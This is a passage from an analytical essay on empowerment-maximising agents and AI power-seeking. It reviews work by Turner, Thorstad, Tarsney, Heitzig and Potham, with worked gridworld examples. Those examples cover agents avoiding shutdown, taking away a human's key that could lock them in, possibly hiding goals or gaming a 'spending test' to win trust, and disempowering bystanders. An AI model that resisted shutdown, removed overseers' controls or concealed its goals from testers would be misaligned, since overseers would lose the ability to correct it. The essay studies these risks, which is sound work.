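| One of the other six | 6.64 bits | 126b |

With this remedy, the agent is reluctant to enter the wrong room but only slightly reluctant to enter the right one. Ordinary empowerment can't distinguish between them in this way. No other remedy here adjusts the agent's caution to what it would give up.

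Someone has to supply the weights, but empowerment was meant to make such knowledge unnecessary. If the weights are wrong, the agent strongly resists the choice it should make. The assistant in Du and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness when its list of possible goals left out the real one.

Heitzig and Potham raise a related problem for their own measure. It counts possible goals, so splitting one goal into ten variations gives it more influence, and some goals have many more variations than others. They consider making every state a possible goal, but this would again count outcomes that matter to nobody. They also suggest that a robot could start without knowing people's goals and update its beliefs as it observes them. Adjusting how quickly it learns and forgets would move it between maximising people's options in general and helping with one goal. They leave this for future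 work.

### When a commitment gives someone else more options

An objective based on options doesn't have to discourage commitment. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design an objective for a robot that increases what people can achieve. The robot doesn't try to work out what a person wants. For each goal the person might have, it estimates the chance that the person would achieve it, and combines these chances into

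power = log₂ Σ (chance of achieving the goal)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so the measure favours reliable outcomes, and the researchers argue for a value of 2. ("Soft" maximisation means that the robot usually, but not always, picks the actions with the highest scores, in case the measure has left out something important.)

In the button example, a person wants a robot to do task A or task B, but the robot doesn't know which. The robot can do one task immediately. It can make a binding promise to do A if the person presses button 1 and B if they press button 2. Or it can wait for a button press without promising anything, then respond as it likes.

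| What the robot does | Chance of success if the person wants A | Chance if the person wants B | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does task A immediately | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |
| Responds to the buttons without saying how | 50% | 50% | −1 bit |
| Promises a task for each button, and the person always presses the right one | 100% | 100% | 1 bit |
| Makes the same promise, but the person presses the wrong button one time in five | 80% | 80% | 0.36 bits |

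Without a promise, the person can only guess which button to press, so the robot's unstated plan to respond correctly doesn't help. The promise gives the person a real choice. When ζ is 2, the robot makes the promise if it expects the person to press the right button more than about 71 percent of the time.

To produce this result, the researchers had the robot assume that the person expects the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. They write that they chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not because it is realistic. In the button example, the conclusion would be the same if the person expected the robot to choose at random.

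Heitzig and Potham (2026) give a more general result. They assume that the robot can bind itself at the start to any fixed rule of behaviour, that it always picks the best action, and that it deals with one perfectly rational person. This person thinks the robot might take any action it hasn't ruled out, and doesn't care about the promise for its own sake. Under these conditions, promising to follow the plan it already had is never worse for the robot than promising nothing, and is usually better. The person can do as well as before by ignoring the promise, and knowing what the robot will do can let them choose a better response for each goal. Their chance of achieving each goal therefore can't fall.

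The proposition also states that no other promise would be better, but the button example contradicts this. Without a promise, the robot's best plan is to do one fixed task whatever the person presses, which is worth 0 bits. Promising to follow that plan is also worth 0 bits, while promising a different task for each button is worth 1. The proof only compares different responses by the person to the same robot behaviour, so it doesn't cover promises to behave differently. The case for making some promise still holds.

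The same objective can also make the robot cautious without making it delay forever. Suppose a person gives the robot an order whose effects it can't undo, makes a mistake one time in ten, and values an outcome 1 percent less for each step of delay. The discounted chance that the person gets what they want is 89 percent if the robot obeys at once and 96 percent if it asks for confirmation once. Further requests lower the chance. (The 2025 paper puts the best number of requests at two, because its formula leaves out part of the delay.) The robot eventually obeys because the person gains no power from a choice it never carries out.

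This calculation assumes that the robot considers only the person's current power. Heitzig and Potham find that a robot that also values the person's later power asks more often, because each delay lets the person keep the choice for longer. Some commitment aversion therefore returns, now on the person's behalf. Hoarding can also return. In another of their examples, the robot opens boxes of switches, gives the person the few they can read, and keeps the rest because handing them over would take time.

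The evidence for commitment is theoretical. Heitzig and Potham also trained a robot in a small gridworld where a locked door separated a person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The objective can therefore produce helpful behaviour without information about the person's goal, but the experiment gave the robot no opportunity to make a promise.

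The result doesn't carry over to a robot that counts only its own options. After the person presses a button, a robot that has promised nothing can still do A or B, so it has 1 bit of empowerment, while one that has made the promise can do only one of them and has 0 bits. If everything else stays the same, giving up actions can't raise an agent's own empowerment, because it has fewer action sequences to choose from.

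Even a robot that maximised the person's empowerment, in the original sense, would have no reason to make the promise. If it planned to respond to the buttons, the person's choice would determine the outcome whether or not the robot announced its plan, so their empowerment would be 1 bit either way. The measure doesn't account for whether the person knows which button does what. Heitzig and Potham's robot makes the promise because its objective depends on what people can knowingly achieve.

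A robot that maximises only its own options might make a promise if someone rewards it with more options. Suppose a workshop owner admits only robots that have bound themselves to a set of rules. The robot will accept the rules if entering the workshop lets it reach more outcomes than the rules prevent. It has no reason to make a promise that helps with a task but doesn't give it more options.

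## Is this an explicit drive for power?

An agent that maximises empowerment seeks a narrow kind of power for its own sake. In that sense, a robot that makes promises only in return for more options is a power-seeker. But power over others is not its goal. The objective contains no term for other people, so any harm to them is a side effect.

### Is empowerment a measure of power?

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and their measure, POWER, puts a number on this. For a state s and a discount factor γ,

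POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state, and V* is the largest discounted total reward an agent could collect under R, starting from s. E is the average over some distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent is already there and cannot control that reward. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

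Suppose each of the eight places in the hub example has a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a locked room collects that room's reward, so the room's POWER is 0.5. An agent in the hub can go to the best of the eight places and stay there, so the hub's POWER is 8/9, or 0.889. The hub also has higher empowerment, at 3 bits compared with 0 for the locked room.

Empowerment and POWER differ more when the agent can undo its moves. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With unlocked doors and γ = 0.95, the hub and a room therefore differ in POWER by at most 0.05. The hub still has 3 bits of one-step empowerment, while the room has only 1.

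Turner and colleagues argue that POWER is the better measure for agents that collect rewards over time. They object that empowerment depends on an arbitrary horizon and ignores the discount factor. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment changes with whether the horizon is odd or even, so it never settles on a long-run value.

They also show that empowerment can miss control over what happens along the way. Suppose an agent walks through one of two rooms and then settles permanently in one of two gardens. In one building, each room leads to its own garden, while in another, either room leads to either garden. In both buildings, the agent has two possible outcomes after any number of steps, so empowerment is always 1 bit. But the second building lets the agent choose the better room and the better garden independently. With uniform rewards and a discount factor of 0.5, POWER is 0.62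 in the first building and 0.67 in the second. There are two possible paths through the first building and four through the second, and Turner and colleagues accept that measuring control over whole paths, instead of only final states, might repair empowerment.

Both POWER and empowerment count outcomes that an agent could reach, even if it has no way to work out how. Some sequence of actions would lead a person to buy the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that this person has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER that averages over what the agent would achieve with the policies it can find.

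No single number can measure power for every purpose. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) treats an agent's power as the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. It proves that no complete ranking of positions can always predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. The proof uses two positions, shown here with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to a half and leave the other three with a sixth each.

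| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Value to an agent that dislikes only one outcome | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Value to an agent that wants only one outcome | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The veto position has higher empowerment whatever the agent wants. But with 20 outcomes, the other position scores slightly higher, at 0.079 bits against 0.074, although both agents' preferences stay the same. Empowerment measures power in the sense of how much an agent can influence, but it doesn't reliably show how useful that influence would be.

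### Power as a means

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. Most work on power-seeking treats power as an instrumental goal. Turner and colleagues asked when an agent that maximises an ordinary reward, rather than power itself, would still do best by keeping its options open.

Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors and can't come back. The left door leads to a single room it can't leave. The right door leads to a suite of three rooms, and the agent can stay in any of them or move between them, but can't leave the suite. With uniform rewards, going left leads to a POWER of 0.5 and going right to 0.75.

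If the only reward is in the left-hand room, the agent should go left. Now move that reward to each of the five places in turn:

- When it is in any of the three rooms in the suite, going right is best.
- When it is in the left-hand room, going left is best.
- When it is at the fork, the direction makes no difference.

Going right wins by three to one. Turner and colleagues prove that this option never loses such a vote, whatever set of rewards we start with, because the suite contains a copy of everything the left-hand room offers. This is what they mean when they write that keeping options open is optimal for "most" reward functions. They prove in the same way that keeping options open leads to higher POWER for most distributions of reward functions.

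The rearrangements can still split evenly between favouring left and favouring right. Suppose one place is worth 0 and the other four are worth 1. Going right is better if the 0 is in the left-hand room, and going left is better if it is in the first room of the suite, which the agent has to pass through. In the other three cases, both directions are equally good. "Most" therefore means that at least as many rearrangements favour going right as favour going left. It refers to rearrangements of the same rewards, not to the goals that designers are likely to give an agent. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some rearrangements are more likely than others.

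This result holds at any discount factor, but few environments contain such exact copies. A second result requires less symmetry and covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward, which depends on where they end up. These agents tend to avoid any particular state they could not leave, including being shut down. In Pac-Man, for example, going towards a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible end states, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

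An agent that maximises an ordinary reward behaves differently from one that maximises empowerment. In the hub example with uniform rewards, the best of the eight places is a room rather than the hub seven times out of eight. The reward-maximising agent therefore usually leaves the hub at once, even though no state has higher POWER than it does. Turner and colleagues similarly conclude that a robot in a room tends not to stay idle at any particular spot, such as the centre. The ant-like robot that maximised its empowerment, however, went to the centre and stayed there.

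Gaining more power can even be suboptimal for most reward functions. In one environment, Turner and colleagues found that an action leading to a POWER of 3/4 was optimal for only a third of random reward functions, while one leading to a POWER of 2/3 was optimal for the rest. This could happen if a short road led to two towns, and a longer road led to the same two towns and a third. A traveller should take the longer road only if the third town is the best of the three, but one who maximised empowerment would always take it.

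These theorems assume that agents act optimally, which real agents rarely do. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends them to decision procedures that are "retargetable", meaning roughly that a change in their settings can redirect them from one outcome to another. Turner also argues that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of possible settings that lead to power-seeking. This extension makes the result more relevant to trained systems, but the result is still a count over possible settings and doesn't show which ones training will produce.

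### What the theorems leave open

The fact that power is useful doesn't mean agents will pursue it, let alone pursue it regardless of the consequences. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates these three claims and argues that the case for catastrophic risk needs the last one. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

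This objection is weaker when applied to an agent that maximises only empowerment, because such an agent pursues options by design and has no other values that could restrain it. Whether it would go to extremes depends on its horizon, what it can sense and what its environment allows.

Thorstad's second objection is that we learn little about what an agent will do by rearranging its values, because it acts on the values it has. Empowerment is a clear example. As a reward function, it gives the hub 3 bits and each locked room 0. If we move the 3 bits to each of the eight places in turn, seven of the eight arrangements would send the agent into a room, but the agent that maximises empowerment stays in the hub. The theorems were meant for agents whose goals are unknown, and this agent's goal is known.

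Thorstad also questions whether the threat would last. Suppose designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states. An agent can move freely within Dreamland, perhaps by counting different numbers of sheep, but can never leave. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most reward functions would favour entering if the network were large enough. Thorstad argues that if agents would enter, designers have a simple way to contain them. If agents would instead realise that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour, and the argument about shutdown fails too.

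An agent that maximises empowerment can't treat the states as much the same, because it counts every difference it can perceive. Suppose Dreamland has 4,096 states and the agent can reach any of 1,000 places outside it in one step. With a one-step horizon, the agent has 9.97 bits of empowerment at the entrance and 12 bits inside, so it goes in and stays. With a two-step horizon, it has 12.31 bits at the entrance, so Dreamland still attracts it, but it stays at the entrance, like the agent outside the hall with 16 positions.

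Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that most agents would want power. If one position offers every possibility that another does and at least one more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would make some sacrifice or take some risk to reach it. More money, energy or computing power might expand an agent's options in this way.

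However, real choices usually open up some possibilities and close off others, and the result often gives no prediction in those cases. Tarsney thinks the result is most informative about agents that have a realistic chance of almost absolute power, because being able to bring about nearly anything appeals to almost any agent. It is less informative about a world in which many agents hold each other in check, because seeking power there is risky and may rule out other good outcomes, such as a quiet private life.

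An agent that maximises empowerment has an objective that ranks every position, so it is easier to predict than an agent with an unknown goal. It is also less sensible, because it would choose the veto over the favoured outcome even if it had only one wish.

### Control as the final goal

The best argument for calling this a drive for power is that the agent seeks power for its own sake. A builder who needs 1,000 bricks stops collecting them at 1,000 and then uses them. An agent that maximises empowerment has no task whose completion would make further options worthless, so it stops only when it can't reach a state with more empowerment or when its horizon is too short to include one.

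Some advocates of empowerment accept that maximising it is the same as seeking power. They argue that options help with nearly every long-term goal, so an advanced agent that maximised its own empowerment would seek knowledge, wealth, health and influence, much as an ambitious person might. They also expect agents with different final goals to look alike for a long time, because all would start by gathering the same means. On this view, an agent's words and actions would not reveal its final goal.

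But the agent can pursue something much narrower than power in the everyday sense, as with the coins left on the shop counter and the robot that stood by its ball. In the right setting, an agent with a long horizon and wide-ranging sensors might take over a factory, but the same formula might leave it standing next to a switch if it were given a different list of variables.

People who want power usually also want to use it, or at least want others to recognise it. The agent is rewarded for neither. It would get the same reward from a group of 64 obedient employees as from a dial with 64 positions, if both gave it 6 bits of control. It therefore has no preference for dominating people, but also no reason to treat them differently from a dial.

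The phrase "an explicit drive for control over its own future perceptions" therefore describes the objective accurately. Whether this amounts to a drive for power in practice depends on the horizon and variables the designer chooses.

### The spending test

Agents that want options for their own sake and agents that want them as a means may gather the same resources while they don't know what they will need. They behave differently once they have a reason to use up their options. One could therefore tell the two apart by offering an agent a known task that uses up every option it has.

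We can test this with the hub and its seven locking rooms. The agent knows that one room is worth W and the others are worth nothing. The task won't change, no other task will follow, and waiting will reveal nothing new. The predictions below use a discount factor of 0.95.

| Agent | Room worth 1 | Room worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Values options only as a means to the task | Enters | Enters |
| Values the task and receives a bonus of 1 per bit at every step | Stays in the hub | Enters |
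| Values only empowerment | Stays in the hub | Stays in the hub |

The test can also measure how strongly an agent values options for their own sake. Since the threshold for entering is 57 times the bonus per bit, an agent that refuses a room worth 19 but enters one worth 21 has a bonus of about 0.35 per bit.

The conditions matter, because an agent that wants options only as a means may also have good reasons to refuse. It might expect more information or another task. It might also have a hidden goal and be saving its options for that, in which case it would refuse the task on offer but spend everything on the one it cared about. The test should therefore include many different tasks. An agent that accepts some and refuses others probably has a goal that those tasks serve, while one that refuses all of them is more likely to want the options themselves. (No finite list of tasks can rule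 out a goal that the tester hasn't thought of.)

Entering a room isn't proof of good intentions either. An occupancy agent would eventually enter one at random, so the tester should check whether the agent enters more often when the room has a reward. An agent that valued its options might also try to pass to gain the tester's trust. But if completing the task uses up every option, and the agent believes the loss is permanent, it has no reason to do this, because it would have no options left to use the trust for.

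The tunnel experiment by Catenacci Volpi and Polani comes close to this test, but the agent stopped partly because of their method of calculation.

The test partly answers the worry that an agent's behaviour can't reveal its final goal, since an agent that reveals little while it gathers resources reveals more when it spends them. That evidence may come too late, because an agent could gather a great deal before anyone offered it a task worth spending everything on.

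### Harm as a side effect

An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who all want the same toppings but would agree to any other choice one of them suggested, so each of them has complete power over the order. When people want different things and won't give way, power becomes at least partly a contest, because one person can get their choice only if the others can't block it.

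The agent may harm people who compete with it for resources, as with the coins in the shop, or who can restrict it. Suppose a person holds a key that would permanently lock the agent in the hub, and there is a 2 percent chance at each step that they will use it. If the person also fetches things for the agent, it has 16 possible outcomes instead of eight, or 4 bits of empowerment instead of 3. In the table, the discount factor is 0.95 and the agent keeps its full empowerment until the person locks the hub.

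| Situation | Empowerment per step | Chance of being locked in, per step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other person | 3 bits | 0 | 60 bits |
| Person with a key | 3 bits | 2% | 43.5 bits |
| Helpful person with a key | 4 bits | 2% | 58.0 bits |
| Helpful person with a key, used less often | 4 bits | 1% | 67.2 bits |
| Helpful person without a key | 4 bits | 0 | 80 bits |

The agent would accept a helper who had a 1 percent chance of locking it in, but would rather be alone if the chance were 2 percent. It does best by keeping the helper and taking away the key. Its calculation leaves out the person's loss of control, so it can do this without disliking the person or wanting power over them.

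This also shows why removing people altogether might be a poor way to keep options open. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with. In this example, that gives the agent a reason to keep the helper around, but not to let the helper keep the key.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that give enough weight to the future would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they write that nobody yet formally understands when seeking POWER disempowers other agents.

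Some direct evidence comes from agents that maximise their own empowerment. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated two pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum, and its empowerment covered only that pendulum's angle. The empowerment calculation treated the other agent's actions as noise. The agents took turns working out their best range of actions given the other's, until neither could improve. Each then moved to raise its own empowerment.

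When one agent was much stronger, it usually swung its pendulum upright and held it there, and the tendon kept the weaker agent's pendulum from rising. When the two had similar strength, both could get their pendulums upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. When one agent maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other could often get its pendulum upright even when it was too weak to do so alone.

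The stronger agent gained from a position that restricted its neighbour. Its objective neither rewarded nor penalised the restriction itself.

But agents that seek their own empowerment don't always harm each other. Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that moved at a constant speed and tended to line up with their neighbours. Without any further control, they all ended up moving in the same direction, and their average empowerment fell because each had less influence over its own direction. When every agent maximised its empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

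These simulations show that domination can arise without any reward for it, but that it depends on the agents' relative strength and how they affect each other. The agents had no resources to hoard, no tasks to complete and no way to disable each other, so the simulations don't show whether these would change the outcome. The empowerment estimates also treat actions as small disturbances to how the system would move on its own, which may be a poor approximation when an agent can make drastic changes.

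Third parties can lose out even when the agent is trying to help someone. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested two assistants, one that maximised its user's effective empowerment and one that inferred the user's goal. The user shared a five-by-five grid, with walls and movable boxes, with a bystander. The researchers measured empowerment over three steps and compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander lost empowerment, out of 100 for each assistant.

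| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one grid, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box that would have freed them. Neither assistant had information about what the bystander wanted.

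Yang and colleagues define any loss relative to the random assistant as disempowerment. If they applied this definition without a minimum size, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would produce a loss in about half of the grids. By that standard, the 27 percent for the assistant that maximised empowerment suggests that the bystander was usually no worse off. The 96 percent for the assistant that inferred the user's goal is much harder to explain by chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to prevent it. The assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to do this, because its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

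This is only indirect evidence about an agent that maximises its own empowerment, since the assistant worked for someone else. But the bystander is in a similar position, because neither objective includes them. Yang and colleagues also added the bystander's empowerment to the objective. In 52 percent of the 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this change increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. The user collected less reward as a result.
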